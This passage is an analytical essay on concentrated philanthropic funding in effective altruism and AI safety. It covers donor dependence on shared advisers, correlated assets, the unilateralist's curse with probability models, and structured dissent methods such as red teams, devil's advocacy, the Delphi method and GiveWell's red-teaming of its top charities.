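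A donor stopped deferring to his adviser, which is what critics of shared advice usually ask for, but this caused trouble because so few other donors could take his place. If one funder provides 80% of the money for a subject, its departure removes 80% of the subject's budget, even if the subject received only 1% of the funder's budget.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, blamed Coefficient for much of this dependence. He had worked on grant programmes meant to bring in more donors, and said Coefficient had declined to support them and discouraged him from continuing. Coefficient had also stopped funding Lightcone, so he was not neutral. Another commenter found the refusal reasonable, because Tallinn was already paying for such programmes and one funded by Coefficient would hardly have been independent of it. Moskovitz also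 wanted more funders, and was sorry to hear that Coefficient might have discouraged Habryka.

They disagreed more sharply about whether other donors could still rely on Coefficient's advice. Berger said Coefficient was still open to working with new funders in the abandoned areas, and would look for such funders. Habryka doubted that its staff could advise a new donor without considering how the grants would reflect on Moskovitz. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he also claimed that staff would propose a project only if it was obviously free of reputational risk. Coefficient sent the hosts a written response. One listener thought Habryka had misread Moskovitz, who may simply have found some of the work morally wrong. Moskovitz had complained that people kept reducing his reasons to public relations, and said he did not want to find out he had paid for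 a platform for someone he loathed.

This was a shared mistake only if other donors left too, and most of the evidence suggests they didn't. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a forum discussion, someone from the research group Rethink Priorities reported that the Navigation Fund had promised to sustain the group's work on insects through 2026. The group's work on digital minds had found some replacement money but no long-term commitment. Other donors could still have taken the withdrawal as a judgment on the work's merit, despite the statement. One commenter under Berger's post knew several people who treated Coefficient's budget split as the right one for their own budgets.

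Good Ventures admitted that it was "very likely" leaving significant opportunities unfunded. Later, in 2025, Coefficient Giving roughly estimated that it could typically offer outside donors AI safety projects two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures was funding. If that is right, $10 million from a new donor would do as much good as another $20–50 million from Good Ventures. The estimate appeared in Coefficient's own appeal for donors. It also covers more than the abandoned areas, since some groups are good value for outside donors simply because they need more than one source of income.

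In October 2025 Good Ventures partly changed its mind. It became open again to supporting work on digital minds, and to considering a wider range of conservative AI policy groups case by case. Berger, who announced this, did not think it was a huge change, because Coefficient could already send many such projects to other donors.

### The FTX Future Fund

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in 2022 was a shared failure, but not mainly one of strategy. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues launched the fund in February, planning to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to 262 grants and investments, many of them meant to reduce catastrophic risks. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund's staff resigned, and grantees who had relied on its promises to hire people lost the money. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried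 of fraud. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several organisations in the effective altruism movement (which tries to use evidence to do the most good), also had to return to FTX's estate about $27 million it had received.

Many people had trusted Bankman-Fried partly because others did. A charity could reasonably assume that someone with more expertise had checked his business. Professional investors, who had put about $1.8 billion into FTX, also misjudged it. No small charity could have audited a cryptocurrency exchange, so accepting the money was not obviously a mistake given what people knew.

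Charities could more easily have avoided relying on FTX's money. Even without suspecting fraud, a charity could see that a new fortune in a volatile industry might disappear, and it could have waited for the money to arrive before hiring. Moskovitz wrote under Berger's post that when FTX appeared, it had felt as if "plurality was happening" among funders. A commenter replied that they had warned at the time that two large funders were not enough. Moskovitz said he had never thought two were enough, but had expected more to follow.

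Having a second funder also did not protect the first one's reputation. Outsiders treated Moskovitz as another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview, although the two had separate fortunes and staff. Donors can thus suffer for one another's misconduct even when they don't share judgments or assets.

Recipients should be less likely to have to return money from Anthropic's staff. Transformer quoted Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project to detect new pathogens, as saying that nobody could claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. (Kaufman has donated to Transformer's publisher.) Gifts not yet made could still lose value.

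### Correlated judgments and correlated assets

Donors have correlated assets when their fortunes tend to fall at the same time, whether or not they share judgments.

Suppose ten donors each plan to give $10 million next year from shares that have a 20% chance of losing 70% of their value. Their expected total is $86 million. If they all hold shares in the same AI company, there is a 20% chance that the total drops to $30 million. If they hold shares in ten unrelated companies with the same risk, the chance that the total falls below $50 million is less than one in ten thousand. Donors who hold the same shares can lose most of their budgets together even if each has a different adviser. Varied investments make their total giving steadier, but if they all rely on one adviser, they can still spend it on the wrong thing for decades.

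Donors can reduce the first danger by selling some of their AI shares and buying other investments, and the second by finding different advisers. FTX's grantees needed a third kind of protection, which was to avoid depending on any single donor.

TNW argued that the case for checking AI companies would grow stronger just as their shares fell, but that depends on why the shares fell. If a serious accident caused the fall, the field would have less money when it needed more. If the shares fell because progress in AI had stalled, the danger would probably have shrunk along with the budget. Holding AI shares can be a sensible hedge for a donor who worries about rapid progress, since the shares will probably be worth most in that case. The hedge works badly for a charity that has to pay salaries every year.

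Expected AI wealth already affects spending. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving promised GiveWell's recommended health charities $175 million for 2026, and it later raised that to $1 billion. It said it made the one-off increase because it expected far more philanthropic money for such work in future. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* objected that two of the largest funders in effective altruism now depended on the same volatile source. If the new money never comes, charities that expanded in 2026 may have to shrink, although they will have helped many people in the meantime.

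Donors who own the same assets can also come to the same judgments. Suppose a donor owns $100 million of Anthropic shares and intends to give away 80% of them. A campaign asks for money to raise the chance of a legal pause in AI development by one percentage point, and a pause would halve the share price. If the campaign achieves this, the donor's expected loss is $500,000. Promising the shares to charity doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because $400,000 of that loss would be money meant for charity. Even a completely unselfish donor could refuse the campaign to protect funding for other good causes, and thousands of colleagues with similar shares would have the same reason to refuse.

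That shows that an incentive exists, but not that anyone acts on it, and nobody has measured its effect on grants. Carlsmith acknowledged the problem when he took Anthropic shares along with a job shaping Claude's behaviour. He planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave or for the shares to lose value, but accepted that some risk of distortion remained. A reader asked why he took the shares at all, since he might someday have to conclude that a model was unsafe to release.

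Groups that examine AI companies follow different rules about such money. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes nothing from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from the companies. As of March 2026, several others, including the Center for AI Safety, had published no policy on gifts from the companies' employees. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has pointed out that its employees could become major donors to groups that might do the reviews.

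### Will the new donors choose for themselves?

Much of the 2026 debate about AI wealth has been over whether Anthropic's employees will choose their own grants or leave the choice to Coefficient and GiveWell. Lewars (2026), in *How (not) to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, assumed that many would rely on evaluators they already trusted, and advised charities to impress those evaluators instead of sending cold emails to employees. Jack Lewars runs Ultra Philanthropy, which advises large donors and manages its own health fund, so he gains if donors look beyond Coefficient and GiveWell. He disclosed this and told readers to discount his arguments accordingly.

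His main argument, in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, was that the number of funders in a field matters less than whether anyone could replace the largest one if it left, and for many of Coefficient's grantees nobody could. He has sat in strategy meetings where charities asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He also doubted that the established organisations could spend the money. GiveWell directed $418 million last year and Coefficient over $1 billion, and he was sceptical that any large organisation could more than double in a year. Doubling would bring the two to about $2.8 billion next year, compared with the $37 billion a year that Ransohoff estimated for all causes. The $2.8 billion figure is somewhat high, because some of Coefficient's money passes through GiveWell and is counted twice.

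Lewars accepted several objections. New funders would compete for the same few experienced grantmakers, would probably make worse grants at first, and might think alike if they hired from the same circle. He replied that donors could recruit elsewhere, for example among the roughly 260,000 aid workers who had recently lost their jobs. He also thought a few large funders could manage the risk of one of them backing a harmful project by sharing information with each other.

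Like a second adviser, a second funder can help even if it is less accurate than the first and prone to similar mistakes. Suppose the first wrongly rejects a good approach 15% of the time, the second does so 25% of the time, and the correlation between their mistakes is again 0.36. The approach then goes unfunded about 9% of the time, compared with 15% with only the first funder. However, the second funder would also fund some bad approaches that the first rejected.

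Coefficient has praised Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund for advising donors independently, and has not asked to be anyone's only adviser. Berger argued that it was becoming less accurate to see Coefficient as a single top-down funder, because its donors had different aims. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported that the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures had more than doubled in a year. Those donors provided 15% of Coefficient's total in 2024, and the total grew by just over 50%, which implies that their share in 2025 was at least roughly a fifth. More donors make Coefficient less dependent on Moskovitz's fortune and preferences, but they add independent judgments only if they sometimes reject its advice.

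Some people see little harm in donors outsourcing their decisions. Kat Rosqueta, who directs a centre for philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, told Transformer that people who work hard in one corner of technology have little time to understand other problems, so they need someone to help them. A reader of Transformer's article asked why anyone should worry if donors trusted others to pick thoroughly vetted charities that could save millions of lives. That argument is stronger for malaria nets than for AI risk, where evaluators get so little feedback. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who often criticises effective altruism, would like Anthropic's employees to use their money to improve their own industry, since they know it better than almost anyone.

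The new donors' knowledge may not make them independent of the advisers, though. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Some of the new donors may therefore already agree with Coefficient on many questions and make similar grants without consulting it.

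Berger told Smith that Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much money to expect, because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals. Outsiders may find it hard to tell what those individuals decide. Coefficient's public grants database has generally left out money that donors other than Good Ventures gave on its advice, partly to avoid taking credit for their work.

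## The risks of donors acting alone

If the new donors decide independently, one of them may fund something that all the others rightly think is harmful. The chance that a harmful project goes ahead rises as more people gain the power to start it alone, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates it with Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

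### Ten donors and one harmful project

Suppose a project has a true value of −1, on a scale where a good project is worth +1. Each donor estimates the value with a normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and funds the project if the estimate is above zero. A donor therefore funds it only if the error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N independent donors funds it is

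1 − 0.841ᴺ,

which is about 50% for four donors and 82% for ten.

These donors are unselfish and unbiased, each as likely to guess too low as too high, but the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Auctions have the same problem, called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. As a group grows, its average estimate gets closer to the true value, as in Condorcet's theorem, but its highest estimate rises further above that value.

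Now suppose the project is worth +1. If all ten donors follow one adviser whose estimates are as error-prone as their own, the adviser wrongly rejects the project 16% of the time, and then nobody funds it. Ten donors judging independently would all reject it only about once in 100 million cases (0.159¹⁰).

### Which arrangement does better

Moving from one shared adviser to ten independent donors rescues the 15.9% of good projects that the adviser would have rejected. It also lets through another 66.4% of the harmful ones (82.2% minus 15.9%). Let *h* be the share of proposals that are harmful, and let each harmful project do *D* times as much harm as a good one does good. Independence is better when

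0.159(1 − h) > 0.664hD.

| Harm from a bad project, relative to the benefit of a good one | Independence is better if the harmful share is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 10 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.24% |

A grant is reversible if donors can stop the project once the harm becomes apparent, and someone can then repair most of the damage. Reversibility lowers *D*, so it can move a grant from the bottom of the table to the top. The curse still causes problems even then. Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that people waste resources undoing mistakes, that the harm may occur before anyone notices, and that donors who disagree may keep undoing each other's work.

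The table assumes that donors can't tell the worst projects from mildly bad ones. When they can, the curse is weak. The chance that at least one of ten donors would fund a project worth −3 is only 1.3%, because an error that large is rare. But if the donors' errors are also three times as large, the chance returns to 82%. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, argued that something like this happens with small chances of extreme harm. There is little data on them, so people rely on models and reach very different conclusions.

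*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) studies a smaller version of the choice, in which two reviewers can either approve projects alone or must agree. These rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree. If projects with one vote each way are worth funding on average, one approval should be enough. Otherwise, both reviewers should have to approve. In the example here, a yes and a no cancel out exactly, so one approval should be enough whenever the average proposal is worth funding.

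They also showed that a mixture of the two can do better than either arrangement. If the ten donors form five fixed pairs, and a pair funds a project only when both members approve, at least one pair funds the harmful project 12% of the time and the good one 99.8% of the time. Both figures are better than the shared adviser's, and each donor has to consult only one colleague.

Mutual funds provide some field evidence that approval rules matter in this way. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) compared 609 of them. Funds where any one manager could buy a stock alone bought an average of 26 stocks a quarter, compared with 16 at funds where managers had to agree. The funds that let managers act alone missed fewer good stocks but made more bad purchases, as the theory predicts. Csaszar couldn't assign the rules at random, though, so other differences between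 the funds may explain some of the gap. The comparison with donors is also limited because fund managers can sell a stock they regret buying.

### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, under which people acting for the common good who could each start or block a project alone should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. The researchers described three ways to follow this principle.

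The most obvious remedy is to share information. If the ten donors average their estimates and act on the result, they fund the harmful project only 0.08% of the time. But sharing takes time, donors may not know who else is considering the project, and people often still disagree after seeing the same facts. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as with a method for making a virus spread more easily.

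Donors who can't talk to each other can each demand a higher estimate before they act. A donor's grant makes a difference only if everyone else has declined, and in that case the donor's own estimate is probably too high. When projects' true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two donors, 1 for four, and about 1.5 for ten. With that last threshold, the ten donors fund the harmful project 6% of the time and the good one 97.5% of the time.

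*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, works through a harder version in which each person has only a yes-or-no signal, so nobody can wait for a stronger one. With 15 fully rational people whose signals are 75% accurate, each should act on a favourable signal at random, only about 15% of the time. A harmful project would still go ahead about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all trusted their signals. A majority vote would bring that below 2%. Caution is therefore a fair substitute for talking when donors have detailed estimates, but it works poorly when they have little more than a hunch.

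The third way is for donors to keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. Any rule that leaves the decision to one person removes the curse, even a rule that the tallest donor decides, though that donor may be a bad judge. Existing laws and customs can also remove it, as can a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms so they could discuss the dangers together, and the pause held until they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. A donor who can't hold a vote can imagine one, and go ahead only if most of the others would probably agree.

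A vote among only the funders ready to pay for a line of research would lean towards approval, because it would leave out those who decided long ago that the research was dangerous. Those funders probably never hired anyone to work on it.

### Conformity when donors share errors

All of those figures are for donors whose errors are independent. The table below adds a case in which the donors' estimates have a correlation of 0.36. This correlation is between estimates, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier correlations between right and wrong answers. A single adviser funds the harmful project 16% of the time and the good one 84% of the time.

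| How ten donors decide | Fund −1, independent | Fund −1, correlated | Fund +1, independent | Fund +1, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough | 82% | 61% | Almost always | 99.9% |
| One is enough, with a threshold of 1.5 | 6% | 5% | 97.5% | 83% |
| Average the estimates | 0.08% | 6% | 99.9% | 94% |
| Six of ten must approve | 0.2% | 5% | 99% | 91% |
| All ten must approve | Almost never | 0.1% | 18% | 39% |

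Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, because ten donors who think alike are less likely to include one who greatly overestimates a project. They also make voting a less effective remedy. A vote still does better than one adviser, but it now rejects the good project 9% of the time, while donors acting alone fail to fund it about 0.1% of the time. When most donors have the same blind spot, a vote overrules the one who doesn't.

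Adding voters would not help much, because shared errors keep a majority's error rate above a minimum. That minimum is about 5% here, according to a formula from Li and Hai. When errors are shared, a higher threshold can lead donors to reject good projects far too often. If ten donors think identically but each use the threshold of 1.5 that suits independent donors, they would reject the good project 69% of the time.

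Before they adopt the principle, donors therefore need some idea of how independent they are. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas warned that lifting the curse could make things worse in a group that already tends to conform too much. Their example of a useful nonconformist was Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. They suggested that Ellsberg might have won a vote on the leak if the public had been included. They also suspected that people like Ellsberg look better in hindsight than they should, because successes are easier to remember than failures. Donors who share an adviser may be a group that already conforms too much.

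### Other costs of independence

Independent donors repeat each other's work. If ten of them each spend $40,000 studying the same $1 million proposal, the research costs 40% as much as the grant. Grantees also spend more time on applications and reports.

Two donors acting alone may also both fill the same charity's budget, leaving it with more than it can use while another charity gets nothing. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* describes the opposite failure. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same favourite charity but different second choices. Each expects the other to fund the favourite, so both fund their second choices and the favourite gets nothing. A shared list of planned grants would prevent both problems. It would also let donors copy each other, so they should write down their own estimates before looking at it.

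Ten separate organisations would also have to hire some weaker grantmakers. If that raised the standard deviation of each donor's error from 1 to 1.5, the chance that at least one of the ten funds the harmful project would rise from 82% to 95%. The good project would still almost always get funded. Weaker grantmakers are a much bigger problem in fields with dangerous proposals than in fields where a bad grant usually just wastes money.

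### A handful of funders who compare notes

Lewars expected there to be fewer than fifteen large funders of comparable size, and thought a group that small could manage the curse by sharing information. He argued that funders who share information are hardly acting alone, while a single dominant funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake.

Having only a few funders does little by itself to prevent a harmful project from being funded. In the example, at least one funder backs the harmful project 58% of the time when five act independently, and 93% of the time when fifteen do. Funders can reduce this risk by sharing their assessments, but how much depends on whether they act on what they hear.

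| Arrangement | Fund −1 | Fund +1 |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 16% | 84% |
| Five who don't talk | 58% | 99.99% |
| Five who each move halfway to the group's average | 20% | 99.9% |
| Five who all act on the average | 1% | 99% |
| The same, with estimates correlated at 0.36 | 8% | 92% |

So Lewars is mostly right. Even when five funders each give their own estimate half the weight, they fund the harmful project only slightly more often than a lone funder does, and they almost never miss the good one. If they act on the average, they do better on both counts, even when they share some errors. But his argument depends on funders being candid with each other. They may hesitate to tell competitors that an applicant is careless or untrustworthy, which may be the most important thing they know.

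Some funders of biology have started to coordinate. NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* commits its signatories, which include the vaccine coalition CEPI and Sentinel Bio, to review the safety and security of proposals before funding them, check on grantees afterwards and share good practice. Each funder still makes its own decisions, so the compact improves individual judgments without creating a joint veto. If such reviews halved every donor's error, the chance that at least one of ten would fund the harmful project would fall from 82% to 21%. That is a large improvement, but the risk would still be roughly the same as with one ordinary adviser. The compact also doesn't cover funders that haven't signed it.

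### Which grants need a shared veto

Most grants don't need one. A shared veto is worth its cost when a grant meets all four of these conditions:

1. If the project goes wrong, it could do far more harm than it would do good if it went right.
2. Nobody could undo most of that harm after noticing it.
3. No regulator, safety board or later funding round is likely to catch the problem in time.
4. One donor could make the project happen alone.

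If any condition fails, one donor should be free to go ahead, which in effect applies the champion rule to the whole field. The third condition comes from Armstrong, who gave the example of a researcher whose software finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because the drug will still go through years of testing. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for extreme risks, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, which lack such checks.

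Donors should be able to veto each other's grants only to prevent harm. *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, a forum discussion, suggests two ways to arrange this. Funders could agree to refuse projects they all consider harmful and otherwise follow their own views, or a central team could screen out dangerous proposals and leave the rest to individual donors. Under either arrangement, a donor could still fund a project that other donors think is useless.

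A single donor should not be able to block a grant either, because that creates the same curse in reverse. If any one of ten donors with independent estimates could block the good project, it would survive only 18% of the time. If a veto required six of the ten, it would stop the harmful project 99% of the time and the good one 0.2% of the time. With the correlated estimates, those figures would be 91% and 5%.

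A trial of clean air in schools doesn't meet the first two conditions, so any donor should be free to pay for it, even if the donors' shared adviser disagrees. Publishing a list of the newly discovered viruses most likely to infect people meets all four, at least until someone sets up a reliable check on such work. A public campaign about AI is harder to classify. It could provoke a backlash that lasts for years, but campaigners and legislators can change course, so the case for letting one donor decide is stronger than it is for the virus list.

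Donors should probably share a veto over money to start a new AI company, since a donor who comes to regret the funding can't close the company. But the early backers of OpenAI and Anthropic belonged to the same small circle, and a vote among them might well have approved both investments. At least some of the votes on such funding should go to people outside the circle who have no shares in the company.

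## Red-teaming and structured dissent

Outsiders can also help by challenging a plan before donors vote on it. Structured dissent is a fixed procedure that brings out disagreement before a group decides. A single foundation or an adviser whom ten donors all follow can use it, which makes it much cheaper than setting up ten independent organisations.

### Four kinds of critic

A foundation about to spend $10 million on vaccines and nothing on clean air could hire a red team, a group that looks for faults in a plan it did not make. The red team might find that the staff took their cost figures from one old study. The foundation could instead ask a board member to act as devil's advocate and argue against the plan, whatever that person thinks of it.

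Dialectical inquiry needs two groups. One defends a foundation's vaccine plan, and the other defends a rival plan built on opposite assumptions, for example that a new disease would spread too fast for any vaccine to arrive in time. The groups then decide together which assumptions to keep. The foundation may also have a board member who sincerely believes it should pay for clean air.

| Critic | Good at finding | Tends to miss |
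|---|---|---|
| Red team | Wrong data, skipped steps, weak evidence | Assumptions it shares with the planners, and anything outside its instructions |
| Devil's advocate | Gaps in the argument for the plan | Better alternatives |
| Two groups with rival plans | The assumptions on which the choice depends | A third option |
| Sincere dissenter | Evidence and alternatives that nobody else had looked for | The dissenter's own errors |

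### Experiments with assigned critics

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had small groups of business students analyse a company's problems with a devil's advocate, by dialectical inquiry, or by talking until they reached a consensus. The two conflict-based methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But students in the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work together again.

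Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's work with the average of its members' individual work. Groups that used either conflict method did significantly better than their average member. Consensus groups did not, so it is unclear what their discussion added.

Later studies differ on which conflict method is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. This time devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions, though the groups using it took longer to finish. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a management game. Dialectical inquiry left the players in the best long-term position,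 and they liked it most, which contradicts the earlier result on satisfaction.

Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy beat the "expert approach", in which people receive an expert's recommendation, but found no clear winner between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summed up the earlier research as favouring both methods over the expert approach. The comparison with the expert approach is the most relevant one for donors who follow a common adviser, because they also receive an expert's recommendation.

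An important weakness of these results is that researchers mostly rated how good the groups' reasoning looked, because they couldn't wait to see whether a real company prospered. A group that has to spend an hour attacking assumptions will write down more of them, but that may not lead to a better decision.

### Sincere disagreement

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that playing a role could replace real disagreement. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes how her team tested this. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and read arguments that seemed to come from other people but were written by the experimenters. Two of these supposed people agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for a high award.

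Some participants believed that this third person sincerely wanted a high award, and others believed that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so any difference in the participants' thoughts had to come from how sincere the dissenter seemed. The devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

In a second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared how a sincere dissenter and three types of devil's advocate affected the number and quality of solutions that people produced. The group knew that one advocate believed the assigned position and that another rejected it, but didn't know the third's real opinion. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. An advocate can therefore lose influence just by accepting the role, even if they believe what they are arguing. In Behavioral Scientist's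 *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explained that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. Nemeth also said that a sincere dissenter can free other people to disagree, even if the dissenter is wrong.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) reached a similar conclusion in a German experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone preferred the same option from the start, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each type also used devil's advocacy. The groups could then ask for more information about the decision. Groups usually prefer information that supports their favourite, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. This was partly because members who disagreed were less confident.

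Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, tested whether disagreement helps when nobody has the right answer. They asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates, and divided the information so that no member could identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members began with different favourites chose better than groups that began in agreement, even when all three favourites were wrong, because they discussed the evidence more thoroughly. They did best when one member favoured the right candidate at the start.

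Two mistaken grantmakers can improve each other's judgment if they are mistaken in different ways. A foundation whose staff all favour vaccines would probably gain more by hiring someone who favours clean air than by assigning a vaccine enthusiast to argue for it. If it can't hire that person in time, a devil's advocate is still likely to be better than accepting the adviser's plan unchallenged.

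### Private first scores

Even a sincere dissenter doesn't help if they keep quiet. Suppose five grantmakers are discussing clean air, and the most senior opens by rating it 3 out of 10. A colleague who had planned to rate it 8 may now say 5.

Before the meeting, each person privately writes down a score for the project and the main reason for it. The chair reveals all the scores at once and asks the people with the highest and lowest to speak first. Everyone then scores the project again. The group keeps both sets, using the second to guide its decision and the first to see how much members disagreed before the discussion. Donors would also need the first scores to estimate how correlated their errors are. The whole process takes a few minutes per project.

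The rule for combining votes can influence people even when they write their scores in private. In *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, Piezunka and Schilke describe how partners at the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson often failed to give promising companies enough votes. The firm changed its rule so that a single yes was enough to approve an investment, but the partners then became much less willing to vote yes, and the new rule did not have the effect they wanted. Piezunka and Schilke found the same behaviour in experiments where people voted secretly and at the same time.

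The voters' caution was reasonable, since a single yes now carried more risk. But because of it, votes under different rules aren't comparable, and a vote may not show what the voter thinks of the project. Grantmakers can avoid much of this problem by recording an estimate, such as a 40% chance that the trial will succeed, before applying the voting rule.

### When seeing other people's estimates helps

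In the Delphi method, experts answer a question separately and anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts answer again in further rounds. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed it in the early 1950s at RAND, an American research organisation. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a certain amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360. Nobody learned the right number, so the narrower range doesn't prove that the experts had become more accurate.

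Lorenz and colleagues (2011) showed why a narrower range of estimates can mislead. They asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, on topics such as geography and crime, and had them answer each question five times. Between rounds, some students saw nothing, some saw the average of their group's answers, and some saw every answer. Students who saw either the average or every answer gave more similar answers and became more confident, but their group's average hardly improved. The true answer became more likely to lie near the edge of the group's range or outside it.

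Simon Farrell pointed out in a reply that the typical student's answer did become more accurate. Da and Huang found the same split between individual and group accuracy among people who forecast company earnings. A donor who wants a good personal estimate should therefore look at other people's estimates, while a group that wants a good average needs its members to answer before they see each other's estimates.

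Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that a group's average estimate can become more accurate when people see each other's answers, depending on who sees whom. They put 1,360 people into groups of 40 and had each person make three estimates. In some groups, everyone had the same number of neighbours and saw those neighbours' average answer. The overall average became more accurate, because people whose first answers were far off tended to change them more. In other groups, one person at the centre was connected to everyone. The average then moved towards that person's answer, which helped only when it pulled the group in the right direction.

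Suppose a trial of clean air in schools would cost $10 million, and four donors estimate $9 million, $11 million, $12 million and $24 million. Their average is $14 million. If the three better-informed donors each move a tenth of the way towards that average and the fourth moves six-tenths of the way, the new average is $12.75 million. If all four moved by the same fraction, the average would not change.

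Suppose that the fourth donor advises the other three. They see only the adviser's figure of $24 million and move 30% of the way towards it, while the adviser doesn't move. The average rises to $17 million. A coordinator using the Delphi method among donors who share an adviser should therefore circulate the middle estimate and the anonymous reasons, and keep the adviser's figure out of the early rounds.

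The Delphi method has a fairly good record in experiments. Rowe and Wright's 1999 review found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Compared with a simple average of independent first answers, they were more accurate in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Most of those studies used questions with known answers, where feedback can draw people towards the truth because somebody in the group knows something relevant. If all the experts have the same wrong idea about how a pandemic would start, more rounds of feedback will only make them more confident in it.

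### GiveWell's red team

The best evidence from a funder comes from GiveWell. Between August and November 2023, about five of its staff spent two weeks on each of its four top charities, looking for errors in the research behind the recommendations. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) explains that most of these staff had little experience with the programmes, so had less reason to defend the earlier work. Colleagues who knew the programmes answered questions and assessed the criticisms, and one to four outside experts reviewed each charity.

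The team found four mistakes that GiveWell thought it should have caught earlier, and ten issues that it had known about but set aside. One mistake was assuming, based on trials about 30 years old, that only about 5% of people would get mosquito nets from somewhere else. GiveWell now estimates that 25–30% of young children would use such nets. The higher estimate made its net campaigns look 20–25% less cost-effective, but didn't change any grants.

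Another mistake did change how money was allocated. GiveWell had relied on a single source for the number of deaths in each place. In the Nigerian states where one of its charities worked, that source's estimates of child deaths were negatively correlated with the United Nations' estimates, so states that looked worse in one source tended to look better in the other.

GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, estimated that red teaming led to about $37 million in 2024 grants that GiveWell would not otherwise have made and stopped about $20 million that it would have, out of roughly $340 million. Checking death figures against several sources accounted for most of both amounts. These checks led to more than $29 million for malaria work in Chad, where the old source had greatly understated malaria deaths.

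These are GiveWell's own rough guesses about what it would have done otherwise. But GiveWell gave outsiders more to check than most funders do, by publishing a forecast of $5–40 million in each direction beforehand. Both results fell within that range.

The exercise was also cheap. Five people spent two weeks on each of four charities, or 40 weeks of work in total. At an assumed $4,000 a week, that would cost $160,000, not counting the helpers or the follow-up research. If the $20 million that GiveWell redirected did only 5% more good in its new use, the gain would be worth $1 million.

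The red team still missed problems. An outside critic later told GiveWell that the main analysis of vitamin A trials showed signs of publication bias, which arises when researchers publish favourable results more often than unfavourable ones. The team's findings did not change GiveWell's general view of the four charities. This may mean the charities are good, or that the team accepted too much of GiveWell's approach.

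Funders of work on catastrophic risk can't easily copy the most valuable part of this exercise, because there is no second set of death figures for a disaster that hasn't happened. Their red teams would have to look for other faults, such as a neglected approach whose cost nobody has estimated or an old warning that nobody followed up.

### AI models as critics

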